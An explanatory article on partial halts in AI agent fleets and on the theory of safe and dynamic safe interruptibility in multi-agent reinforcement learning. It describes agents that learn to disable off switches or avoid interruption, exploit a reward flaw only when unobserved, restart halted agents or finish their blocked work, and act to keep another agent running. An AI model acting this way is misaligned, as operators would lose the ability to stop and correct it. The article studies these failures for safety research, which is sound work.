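# How halting some AI agents in a fleet affects the agents that keep running

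## What a partial halt is and how it can reach the other agents

An AI agent is a model, now usually a language model, that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools that let it edit files, run commands or send messages. Operators often run many agents side by side and eventually want to stop only some of them. A partial halt is any intervention that pauses, terminates, rolls back or retrains some of the agents and leaves the others running. The others may also change, even though the intervention did not target them.

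A fleet is all the agents that one operator runs at the same time. For example, an operator might run a fleet of ten coding agents, all copies of one model working on the same program. Each copy, or instance, has its own task and its own record of what it has done. When an instance finishes a task, it takes the next one from a shared queue, and all the instances write down what they have tried in a shared notes file. The operator then stops instances 3 and 7. Instance 3 was halfway through rewriting the login code, and instance 7 had just added a note that one of the tests is unreliable and the others can skip it. The other eight instances keep running, with the half-finished login code still in the repository and instance 7's advice still in the notes.

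Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents one such fleet, an experimental feature in which separate instances of the model Claude share a task list and a mailbox. An instance that finishes a task can claim the next free one without asking, and the user can shut down a single instance by name. One way to do this is for the lead instance to send a shutdown request, which the recipient may reject with an explanation. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a simpler arrangement, in which sixteen instances with no agent in charge wrote a compiler in one shared repository over nearly 2,000 sessions. An instance claimed a task by writing a text file into a shared folder, and removed the file when it had finished. Every new session began with no knowledge of the earlier ones, so Carlini instructed the agents to keep progress notes for later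 sessions. If an operator stops an instance in such a system after it claims a task but before it removes the file, the task stays marked as claimed until someone deletes the file.

### What each kind of halt leaves in place

An agent's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns input into output. Its context is the text the model is currently working from, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its tool calls. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Reward is the score that a training process uses to make some actions more likely and others less. Memory is whatever the agent has stored outside the current session and can read back later. Credentials are the keys and passwords that let it use accounts and services.

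The four kinds of halt usually leave the following behind:

| | Weights | Context | Memory | Credentials | Unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | unchanged | kept, if the system saves it | kept | usually still valid | waits for the agent's return |
| Termination | unchanged | lost, unless someone archives it | stays until someone deletes it | valid until someone revokes them | stays behind, half done |
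| Rollback | earlier version, if the operator restores the weights | usually cut back or restarted | earlier version, if the operator restores the memory | usually unchanged | local files may revert, outside effects do not |
| Retraining | new | usually lost | kept, unless someone clears it | usually unchanged | waits, or passes to another agent |

A command's name does not reliably indicate which row applies. In the tool that Google Cloud's *Agent Lifecycle* documents, both "stop" and "suspend" destroy the container, the isolated environment in which the agent runs. At the next start, a suspended agent continues its old conversation, while a stopped agent begins a new one. The suspended agent can continue only if its home directory survives, which it may not do on some platforms.

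A pause can also lose some of an agent's state by accident. Coder's *Task lifecycle* lists what survives a pause on its platform. A snapshot of up to 30 recent messages is kept, but the full chat history and the agent's own session survive only with the right settings and storage that outlives the stop. A shutdown script has to save the snapshot and the history. By default, the common container systems give it 10 or 30 seconds before they kill everything, while Coder recommends five minutes. If time runs out, the workspace still stops normally, but the agent may come back to an empty chat history. Even when a pause saves everything, the rest of the fleet keeps working, so Instance 3 would resume at three o'clock with a context that describes the repository as it was at noon.

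Terminating an agent ends one running copy of the model but doesn't change the model itself. The eight other coding agents use the same weights as before, and the operator could start two new instances a minute later that differ from the old ones only in what they have read. An agent's memory, identity and authority can also outlast the running instance. In *L3M* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, retiring an agent removes its running instance and its authority, and a later step removes its memory. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes revoking an agent's active session from deleting its identity. An agent whose session alone has ended may still have its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, which an attacker could take over. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) deliberately keeps an agent's identity separate from the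 instance so that the agent can restart without losing its authority. This makes maintenance easier, but it also means that killing the process doesn't remove authority the agent shouldn't have.

Halting an agent also does not end everything it started. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a different proposal despite the name, points to tool calls still under way and access tokens the agent has passed on. It proposes that the system cancel the calls, revoke the tokens and record a plan for repairing whatever it cannot cancel. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that any agents the halted agent launched can keep running unseen after their supervisor is terminated. *L3M* addresses this by retiring the agent and all its descendants, starting with the deepest.

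Deleting everything at once may not be right either. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, practitioners suggest mapping what depends on the agent, then deactivating it without removing it, and archiving its prompts and context in case the operator needs it back. They also suggest disabling its keys and tokens.

A rollback returns an agent to an earlier version of its weights, instructions or memory. The main difficulty is undoing effects that have spread beyond the agent. When an operator rewinds an agent in *L3M*, the system restores the files that the agent's logged actions changed, but it cannot recall a web request already sent. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep changing after deployment, says a rollback should cover the original memory and the summaries, skills, permissions, cached plans and shared files derived from it. The survey acknowledges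 that earlier studies motivate this requirement but do not prove it. It treats a rollback as limited in scope unless tests show that downstream agents are also free of the old influence. In the ten-agent fleet, restoring instance 7 to its state at 11:00 does not change the instances that read its note at 11:30.

Retraining changes the weights. If all ten instances share one set of weights, the operator cannot retrain just two of them in place. Either all ten instances get the new weights, and the intervention is no longer partial, or the fleet now contains two different models.

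How partial a halt is depends on where the operator applies it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone can halt an agentic system: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. A halt at any one of them leaves something running. If the model stops producing output, other software may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. If the program's server goes down, everyone else who calls the model can still use it. This second case makes a partial halt possible in a fleet of copies. Shutting down the programs behind instances 3 and 7 leaves the other eight running, whereas shutting down the model's servers would stop all ten.

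### Agents that are still learning and agents that are not

Most of what follows depends on whether the remaining agents' weights can change. Suppose the ten instances are being trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a reward and has its weights adjusted accordingly. A halt then becomes part of the experience that shapes the policy. An agent can learn from halts without any notion of having been stopped, as long as some actions tend to be followed by lower reward because the operator steps in after them. One agent's halt can shape another agent in this way. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) starts from this observation.

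A deployed coding agent usually runs on fixed weights. In that case, halting instances 3 and 7 cannot change the models running the other eight instances, only the input they receive. For example, instance 5 may get no answer to a question it sent instance 3, the operator may post a message about the halt, or the queue may grow longer. The same model behaves differently when given different text, and the difference may be large. But if the halt doesn't change an instance's input, it cannot affect what that instance does.

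Even with fixed weights, a halt can affect other agents more slowly, through stored memory and later training. If an instance writes its interpretation of the halt into the notes file, every later session that opens the file starts from that interpretation. Developers can also train the next version on the records of deployed agents, in which case the halt may influence a model that did not exist when it happened.

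These channels differ in how long an effect lasts and what the operator can do about it. An effect that exists only in the context ends with the session. An effect in memory lasts until someone edits the memory, which is easy if they know where to look. An effect in the weights passes to every copy made from them, and the operator can't remove it by deleting text. Agents that rewrite their own skills and instructions can change their behavior permanently even though their weights don't change. In practice, these changes are like those in memory, because they are stored in files that a person can inspect and restore.

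### When a change in the others is a distortion

A spillover effect is the change that a partial halt causes in agents that were not halted. The eight instances would have changed anyway as they worked through the queue, so estimating the effect means comparing them with how they would have behaved without the halt. A distortion is an unwanted spillover effect. Whether an effect is unwanted depends on why the operator stopped the two agents, so the same behavior can be a distortion after one halt and what the operator wanted after another.

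In the first of three cases, the other agents learn about the halt. This can be harmless or even necessary, since one of them has to find out that the login task no longer has an owner. Problems can arise from what else they learn from it. If the notes record that the operator stopped instance 7 for telling the others to skip a test, the remaining instances might stop skipping tests, which is an improvement. They might also keep skipping them and leave it out of the notes, in which case the operator is worse informed than before the halt.

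In the second case, the other agents work around the halt and defeat it. A running agent might restart a stopped one, or use the credentials it left behind to finish an operation the operator had cut off. The running agent may do this without any wish to resist. For example, an agent told to get the build working may restart a stopped process because it seems to have crashed. The design of the software can make this very easy. Google Cloud's tool automatically suspends an agent after about ten minutes of inactivity and wakes it when it is next sent a message. If other agents can send those messages, any of them can end the suspension without meaning to. An operator would probably not welcome such workarounds after any halt, except perhaps one made by mistake.

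In the third case, compensation, the other agents don't interfere with the halt but take over the halted agents' work. Whether they should depends on why the operator halted those agents. If the machine running instances 3 and 7 needs an update, another instance should pick up the login rewrite, which is largely why the agents share a queue. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* recommends that people and agents work in the same threads so that "anyone can pick up where anyone left off".

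The operator may instead have stopped instance 3 because nobody should be rewriting the login code. If the task returns to the queue, instance 5 will take it when it next has time. Instance 5 has the same weights as instance 3 and reads the same task description and notes, so it will quite possibly produce the same rewrite. The operator's dashboard shows two stopped agents, but the work that the halt was meant to end is finished by evening. As far as instance 5 can tell, it has done nothing wrong, because a task freed by maintenance and a task freed by a prohibition look identical in the queue. The same problem extends to work that has already spread. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) observe in *Airlock* that stopping only the faulty agent misses the agents that have already used its output, while stopping everything throws away healthy work.

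Many real halts fall between maintenance and prohibition. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Perez recounts that the company paused the internal activities that used the model without meeting strengthened security controls, while development continued. On that description, OpenAI objected to the conditions of the work, so moving a paused activity into a properly isolated environment would have been fine, but moving it to another poorly secured one would have undone the pause. Similarly, if an operator distrusts instance 7 but still wants its task done, the other instances should take over the task, preferably without using instance 7's notes.

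### The routes from the halted agents to the rest

A halt can reach the remaining agents by six routes, and several may be open at once.

- Training data: if the agents are still learning, the halt changes the record of actions and rewards from which they learn.
- Changed teammates: an agent that learned to work in a group of ten now has to work in a group of eight, where its habits may no longer fit.
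- Load: the tasks and requests that the stopped agents would have handled fall to the others, which may become slower or start to fail.
- Shared state: the files, messages, memories, queue entries and credentials that the stopped agents left behind continue to affect any agent that reads or uses them.
- Mixed versions: after a rollback or retraining of only some agents, old and new versions work side by side and may treat the same message or file differently.
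- Deliberate protection: an agent that finds out about a planned halt may act against its instructions to keep another agent running.

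## How agents learn from another agent's interruption

While agents are still learning, halting some of them can affect the others through the training data. Theoretical work on this effect studies interruptions, which are steps where an outside operator replaces an agent's chosen action with another. A pause is a long run of interruptions in which the replacement action is to do nothing. The first results, for a single agent learning from its own interruptions, show that some learning algorithms are insensitive to them, but this protection doesn't extend to the interruptions of a different agent.

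### A single agent and its own interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1, which is higher because carrying matters more. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot gets no reward for that trip. The average reward for a trip outside is then 0.5, less than the reward for sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although the person only meant to keep it dry.

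To keep the operator's intervention separate from the task, Orseau and Armstrong treat it as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function, I, determines from what has happened so far whether an interruption should begin. For example, I = 1 when someone has pressed the stop button and I = 0 otherwise.
- The probability θ is the chance that the agent then actually follows the operator.
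- The interruption policy, πᴵᴺᵀ, is the behavior the operator imposes, such as stopping all movement.

If π is the agent's own policy, the probability that the agent takes action a is

θ·I·πᴵᴺᵀ(a) + (1 − θ·I)·π(a).

With I = 1 and θ = 0.9, the operator's policy picks the action nine times out of ten. The agent can ignore the button the rest of the time because an agent that the operator always stops at the same place never finds out what lies beyond it, and so can't learn the best policy. Orseau and Armstrong therefore start with a lower θ and require it to rise toward 1 as the agent learns.

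An agent is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some such rising sequence of θ lets its own policy π become optimal for the uninterrupted task. After training, it should act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

Whether an algorithm has this property depends on how it estimates the value of an action. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps these values in a table. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm updates one entry:

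Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one in the square brackets. The new estimate consists of the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, differs in one term:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next. If the operator interrupts at that point, the operator chooses a′, and Sarsa uses its value in the estimate. Sarsa therefore learns the value of actions in an environment with interruptions. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it. Interruptions change which entries Q-learning updates and how often, but not the values those entries move toward.

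Orseau and Armstrong show the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning in an environment with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to state 2 for a reward of 1. In state 2 it can get a reward of 1 again, but the operator may interrupt and force an action with a reward of 0. Without interruptions, moving is better, because a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while staying forever is worth 1.8. If θ is at least 0.5, the value of moving falls below 1.75, so an agent that maximizes reward under interruptions stays in state 1, where the operator never interrupts it. Sarsa converges to this behavior. Q-learning still converges to a value of 2 for moving and 1.9 for staying one more step and then moving, so it keeps entering state 2, where it can be interrupted.

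Sarsa needs only a small change. In the variant that Orseau and Armstrong call Safe-Sarsa, the update draws a′ from the agent's own policy, even if the operator has imposed a different action. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) gets the same result by adding a corrective reward that cancels the effect of a change in policy. This correction is zero for Q-learning but not for Sarsa.

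The guarantee is slow to take effect. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the rate of random exploration and the probability of ignoring an interruption are both a constant divided by log t, where t is the number of steps so far. With both constants set to 1, an agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. Few operators would accept that failure rate in a stop button on a dangerous machine. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ, the probability of obeying an interruption, can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

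*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies the general case in which the executed action may differ from the one the agent chose. It shows that the effect of interruptions on learning depends on which objective the algorithm satisfies in the limit, not on whether the algorithm is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. Q-learning, which is off-policy, ignores interruptions, and so does an on-policy version of Sarsa that draws the next action from the agent's own policy. Algorithms that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward take interruptions fully into account.

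Langlois and Everitt's experiments match their proofs. In a small grid world, an agent could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. Agents trained with Q-learning or the modified Sarsa left the switch alone. Those trained with ordinary Sarsa or an evolution strategy, which tries out variations of a policy and favors those that earn more, learned to disable it. In another test, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy and aborted the real task if the agent exploited a flawed reward in the simulation. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy agent learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. The Q-learning agent tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor aborted the real task every time. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's result arguably preferable because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

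The same insensitivity that makes an algorithm ignore an operator's overrides can also make it ignore damage to its own controls. In a third grid world, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The Q-learning agent drank it because Q-learning calculates the value of each action as if the agent will always be able to carry out its later choices.

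### Why the single-agent result fails in a group

El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam sits in the front car and Bob in the one behind, which can't overtake. Both cars use reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching their destinations quickly and a penalty for driving too close to the car ahead. Without interruptions, they learn to drive fast and keep a safe distance.

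Now Adam often takes over his car and brakes, while Bob never touches his controls. Adam avoids braking when Bob's car is right behind him because he fears a collision. In the interruption scheme, Bob's initiation function is always 0, and Adam's is 1 only when his car is going fast and Bob's isn't too close.

As an invented example, suppose Bob's car earns 1 per minute for driving fast and 0.4 for driving slowly, and loses 0.2 for following too closely. If nobody brakes, keeping a distance earns 1 and tailgating earns 0.8. If Adam brakes half the time whenever Bob's car keeps its distance, keeping a distance earns only 0.7 on average. Tailgating still earns 0.8 because Adam doesn't brake when Bob's car is too close, so Bob's car learns to tailgate.

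Adam's controls still work, but when he wants to brake because of snow, he can't do so safely. The interruptions have taught the other car a behavior that prevents further interruptions, which safe interruptibility should rule out.

Giving each car an algorithm that is safe for a single agent would not solve this. Q-learning protects Bob's car from learning about interruptions of its own actions, but Bob's car is never interrupted. Adam's braking enters Bob's updates through the reward r and the next state s′, and Q-learning cannot distinguish it from traffic or weather. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that someone could deliberately interrupt one car to train the other to drive dangerously. Anyone allowed to stop one agent would then have some influence over what the others learn.

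### Dynamic safe interruptibility

The original definition is also hard to apply to a group because it compares an agent's policy with the optimal one, and in a group an agent's best policy depends on what the others do. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own, but learning algorithms often aren't guaranteed to reach one. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define the property in terms of individual learning updates rather than the policies that learning eventually produces.

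The model has m agents. At each step t, all of them observe the state sₜ and act at the same time, and each then receives a reward and observes the next state. Their combined actions are called the joint action. Each agent i has its own table of Q-values, Q⁽ⁱ⁾, and its own interruption scheme. The system has dynamic safe interruptibility if two conditions hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy.

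The first condition is that the agents keep exploring. There must be a sequence θₜ that rises to 1 such that, for every state s, joint action a and time T, there is a time t > T with sₜ = s and aₜ = a. This means that however long the agents have been running, they will try every combination of actions in every state again.

The second condition is about what they learn from each try. For every agent i, every time t and every possible table q,

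P(Q⁽ⁱ⁾ₜ₊₁ = q | Q⁽¹⁾ₜ, …, Q⁽ᵐ⁾ₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Q⁽ⁱ⁾ₜ₊₁ = q | Q⁽¹⁾ₜ, …, Q⁽ᵐ⁾ₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

The left side is the probability that agent i's table becomes q, given every agent's current table, the state, the action and the probability of interruption. The right side is the same probability without conditioning on the probability of interruption. If the two sides are equal, how often the operator interrupts doesn't affect how agent i updates its table after a given state and action, though it may affect which situations the agents get into.

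How hard the condition is to meet depends largely on what aₜ stands for. A joint action learner observes every agent's actions and keeps a value for each combination, so aₜ is the joint action. An independent learner keeps values only for its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment, so aₜ is just its own action and the condition is much harder to meet.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint action learners satisfy the definition if they explore enough and use a neutral learning rule. A rule is neutral if it doesn't use θ directly and its data don't depend on θ once the state, the joint action and the current Q-values are fixed. Q-learning is neutral because its data consist of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Ordinary Sarsa isn't neutral because its data also include the next action, which the operator may have chosen. The version of Sarsa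 that samples the next action from the agent's own policy is neutral.

The proof follows the update through its two sources of chance. Write F for the learning rule, and sum over every reward r and next state s′ that could follow:

P(new value = q | Q, s, a, θ) = Σ P(F gives q | Q, s, a, r, s′, θ) · P(r, s′ | s, a, θ)

θ drops out of the first factor because the rule is neutral, and out of the second because the environment responds to the agents' actions in the same way whoever chose them. If Adam's car brakes, the effect on Bob is the same whether Adam or the car's software applied the brake. The second condition therefore holds. For exploration, El Mhamdi and colleagues extend the single-agent schedules to several agents. They call the convergence "really slow", but the schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step. An operator who interrupted less would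 permit faster schedules.

In the car example, a joint action learner in Bob's car would keep separate values for "Adam's car brakes while we keep our distance" and "Adam's car drives on while we keep our distance". Adam's braking makes the first combination more frequent without lowering the value of the second. Since Q-learning uses the value of the best joint action to estimate future reward, tailgating to prevent Adam's braking no longer appears to bring more reward.

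This step assumes that the other agents will choose the joint action that is best for Bob's car, which is reasonable when all agents share a goal. Neutral rules with other assumptions exist for agents with conflicting goals, but El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that these rules require each agent to know the others' Q-values.

### A matching game with one interrupted agent

El Mhamdi and colleagues use a simple game to prove that independent Q-learners with a neutral rule and enough exploration don't have dynamic safe interruptibility. Two agents, a and b, each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. The game has one state and a discount factor of 0, so a Q-value is the average reward for an action. In the original proof, the operator interrupts both agents, always pushing a to 0 and b to 1. If b prefers 1 and explores at rate ε, it plays 0 only when it explores,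 picks 0, and isn't interrupted. Agent a's action 0 therefore earns a reward with probability (ε/2)(1 − θ). This probability depends on θ, so the second condition fails.

The spillover is easier to see in a variant where the operator interrupts agent b but never agent a. Suppose b prefers action 0 but, with probability 0.2, explores by picking 0 or 1 at random. Without interruptions, it plays 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The operator interrupts b with probability θ, and each interruption forces it to play 1.

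Agent a earns a reward for action 0 when b plays 0, which happens only if the operator doesn't interrupt b and b chooses 0. The average reward for action 0 is therefore 0.9(1 − θ). Agent a earns a reward for action 1 when the operator interrupts b or when b chooses 1 without being interrupted, so the average reward for action 1 is θ + 0.1(1 − θ).

| Probability of interrupting b (θ) | Value of a's action 0 | Value of a's action 1 | a's preferred action |
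|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1 |

The two values are equal when 0.9(1 − θ) = θ + 0.1(1 − θ), which gives θ = 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. When θ is higher than that, an independent learner in agent a's place changes its preferred action, even though the operator has never interrupted it.

A joint action learner in a's place keeps a value for each of the four pairs of actions, which is 1 if the two agents' actions match and 0 if they don't. None of these values depends on θ. Suppose a plays 0 and the operator makes b play 1, so both get a reward of 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the independent learner lowers its value for action 0 from 0.9 to 0.81. The joint action learner updates only its value for "a plays 0, b plays 1", which stays at 0 because it already matches the reward.

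So far b's preference has been fixed. If b is also an independent learner, the effect can outlast the interruptions. Suppose a explores at the same rate as b and has switched to 1. Then b earns 0.9 on average for playing 1 and 0.1 for playing 0, so b comes to prefer 1 as well. When the operator stops interrupting, neither agent has a reason to switch back to 0.

In the original game this does no harm, because matching on 1 gives the same reward as matching on 0. But if matching on 1 gives a reward of only 0.6, agent a switches to 1 when θ exceeds about 0.58, and b follows. After the interruptions end, each agent gets an average reward of 0.54 for playing 1 and 0.1 for playing 0. They can stay at the worse outcome for a long time, because either agent would get less by switching back alone. Two joint action learners would still have a value of 1 for matching on 0 and 0.6 for matching on 1,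 so they could return to matching on 0 as soon as the operator let them.

Independent learners are nevertheless common, because a table of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. For ten agents with five possible actions each, the table needs almost ten million values per state, while an independent learner needs five. For independent learners, El Mhamdi and colleagues propose telling every agent when an interruption has occurred and removing those steps from the training data.

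### What the definition leaves open

Under dynamic safe interruptibility, interruptions can't create an equilibrium that was impossible without them. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that interruptions can still influence which of several existing equilibria the agents reach, because some entries in the tables receive more updates than others.

This can happen even to joint action learners. In the original matching game, suppose all values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and interruptions of b have led the agents to match on action 1 ten times and on action 0 twice. The value for matching on action 1 is then about 0.65, and the value for matching on action 0 is 0.19. Each update was the same as it would have been without interruptions, but agents that now choose the joint action with the higher value will both play action 1. In the long run both values approach 1, but by then the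 agents may have settled on action 1, and with equal values they have no reason to switch.

The definition also covers only the values, but behavior may depend on other quantities. In the matching game, a joint action learner's values favor matching b, but it still has to predict what b will do. If it predicts from b's past actions and θ was 0.5, b will have played 1 in 55% of steps, so the learner will play 1 too. Its values haven't changed, but it behaves just like the independent learner. El Mhamdi and colleagues respond that the second condition should apply to every quantity the policy uses, including predictions of other agents. That would rule out many natural ways of coordinating with a teammate.

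An operator also may not want the other agents to ignore interruptions. While the operator keeps pushing b to action 1 at θ = 0.8, an agent a that stays with action 0 earns 0.18 per step, and one that adapts earns 0.82. Ignoring interruptions makes sense if they are temporary and the agents should later carry on as before. If the operator has stopped b for good, the rest of the team has to adapt, and whether trained teams can do this well is a separate question. The theory treats all adaptation to interruptions as bias or, in the terms used earlier, every spillover effect as a distortion. This suits a brief safety override better than a permanent termination.

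### Neural networks and later work

All these proofs assume that agents store their values in a table, where updating one entry doesn't change the others. The proof for joint action learners uses this fact explicitly. In a neural network, one set of weights produces all the values, so an update in one state also changes the estimates for others. If interruptions repeatedly push the agents into certain states, the network may fit those states better and the rest worse, even if each update is neutral. El Mhamdi and colleagues raised this problem in 2017 and left it for later work.

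Nobody appears to have published a direct test since. That would mean training a group of neural-network agents, interrupting only one, and comparing what the others learn with what agents learn in a group trained without interruptions. The work from 2018 to 2026 covers parts of the problem.

Some research supports the mechanism behind the matching game. *Interaction-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents with Individual Goals* (2019) describes how repetition can "burn in" one agent's partly successful behavior, so that the other agents adapt to that specific behavior. *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems* (2022) suggests that agents learning together may adapt to their partners' random exploration, or to poor policies that their partners hold only temporarily. Neither paper involves an operator, but an interrupted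 agent also repeats behavior that isn't its own settled policy, and an independent learner can't tell the difference. Neural networks that adapt to a partner's exploration would therefore probably adapt to its interruptions too.

The training method also matters. Language-model agents usually learn through policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly toward actions that led to higher reward. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether policy-search algorithms like these could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt's results for evolution strategies, which also optimize the reward actually received, give some reason for concern, but Langlois and Everitt did not analyze the policy-gradient methods now in use.

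*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) applies a policy-gradient method to a single agent, a simulated drone that flies to a destination among moving aircraft. A supervisor sometimes briefly takes over the steering. The drone's network has a recurrent memory, an internal state that carries information from one step to the next. Training doesn't reinforce or discourage the actions the drone proposed during overridden steps, because the drone never carried them out.

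Conrad and colleagues then compared pairs of flights with identical starting conditions, one with an override and one without. With the standard network, the overridden flight collided after the drone had regained control in 15% of pairs in which the undisturbed flight did not collide. The network's memory was part of the cause. When the researchers copied the memory from an overridden flight into the matching undisturbed flight, without changing the drone's position, the collision rate rose by 4.6%. Wiping the memory after an override made things worse because it also erased useful information. Networks that received a signal marking the overridden steps had collisions in only 4% to 6% of pairs.

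The single-agent theory does not predict this, because it covers what an agent learns from interruptions, not what remains in its memory when one ends. A teammate with a similar memory would also have stored observations of the interrupted agent's unusual behavior. No one has tested whether those observations disturb the teammate's later actions in the same way.

The theory doesn't cover fleets of copies that share weights, because El Mhamdi and colleagues give each agent its own table. If ten instances of a language model share one set of weights during training, the interrupted steps of instance 3 change the weights for all ten. The other nine then learn directly from the interruption, as well as anything they learn from how instance 3 behaves toward them. The fleet would be unaffected only if both the single-agent and multi-agent results held.

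*Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) is the closest work with language models. It applies the framework of modified actions to two agents solving a problem together, one of which intervenes with suggestions. Nath and Krishnaswamy argue that standard training on human preferences leaves the other agent inclined to ignore these interventions, because it produces a policy that is optimal for the task without them but generally not with them. Orseau and Armstrong wanted this insensitivity, but in collaboration it is a fault, because a good collaborator should take up helpful suggestions. Nath and Krishnaswamy's training method penalizes the agent for responding differently when a prompt tells it that the suggestion won't help, and on average it brought the agents to agreement more often.

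However, the result provides little evidence about halts, because an agent can decline a suggestion but not an interruption. The argument also depends on modeling a trained language model as an agent with optimal Q-values, which real training may only approximate.

Other extensions are purely theoretical. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) add an adversary who can create dangerous situations, and show a resulting trade-off between the probability that the agent ends up following the optimal policy and the probability that it escapes the danger. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the off-switch problem, in which an agent can decide whether to let a human switch it off, to several agents. In particular cases, agents that are suitably uncertain about which game they are playing and how rational the human is will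 defer to the human. The designers give the agents these beliefs from the start, so the result doesn't show whether agents would keep deferring after learning from one another's shutdowns.

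## Removing interrupted steps from the training data

In the matching game, agent a changes its preference because it can't tell which of agent b's moves the operator imposed. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose giving it that information through an interruption signal, Θ. Every agent receives the signal at the end of each step, before any agent updates its values. The signal is 1 if the operator interrupted at least one agent during the step and 0 otherwise. The agents discard every step with Θ = 1, which El Mhamdi and colleagues call pruning, and learn from the rest.

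A joint action learner doesn't need the signal because it sees what every agent did. An independent learner's record of a failed match is the same whether b was exploring or the operator forced b's move.

The signal Θ must indicate whether any agent was actually interrupted, but it doesn't have to identify which one. If the operator presses the button and every agent ignores it, as the theory sometimes allows, Θ is 0 and the step stays in the data. Where one central program trains all the agents, that program can remove the interrupted steps, and the agents never need to see the signal. Whether to tell deployed agents about a halt is a separate question.

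### Why pruning works in theory

Suppose agent i takes its own action aᵢ in state s. For given Q-values, the probability that a step left after pruning brings reward r and next state s′ is

P(r, s′ | s, aᵢ, Θ = 0) = Σ P(r, s′ | s, a) · P(a | s, aᵢ, Θ = 0),

where the sum runs over every joint action a that includes aᵢ. The first factor describes how the environment responds to a joint action, which doesn't depend on who chose it. The second describes what the other agents do when the operator interrupts nobody. They then follow their own policies, just as they would without an operator. Neither factor depends on θ, the probability of interruption, so the pruned data look like data from a system without interruptions. This is Lemma 1.

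When the operator interrupts b with probability 0.8 in the matching game, pruning removes four fifths of the steps. In the remaining fifth, b plays 0 with probability 0.9, so agent a's two actions are again worth 0.9 and 0.1, and a keeps preferring 0.

Under Theorem 4, independent learners have dynamic safe interruptibility if they remove interrupted steps from their training data, use a neutral learning rule and explore enough. Lemma 1 establishes the condition on updates. Removing the interrupted steps doesn't affect the exploration proof, which already counted only steps without interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove the result mathematically but report no experiments.

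### How much data remains

Pruning discards a step from every agent's training data if the operator interrupts any agent during that step. If the operator interrupts each of m agents independently with probability 1% per step, pruning keeps an average of 0.99ᵐ of the steps.

| Agents | Steps kept at 1% per agent | Steps kept at 0.1% per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
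| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

If each of 1,000 agents is interrupted independently on 1% of steps, removing every step in which any agent was interrupted leaves about 43 steps in a million. The loss is smaller when interruptions coincide. If the operator always stops all 1,000 agents together, on 1% of steps, only that 1% is lost.

A conference reviewer of the paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues thought that pruning "seems overly strong". In a large fleet, most agents probably don't affect one another at any given step, so an agent could perhaps keep the steps in which only unrelated agents were interrupted. The paper's proof doesn't cover this, and the operator would have to know which agents affect which, which is hard to establish when they share files.

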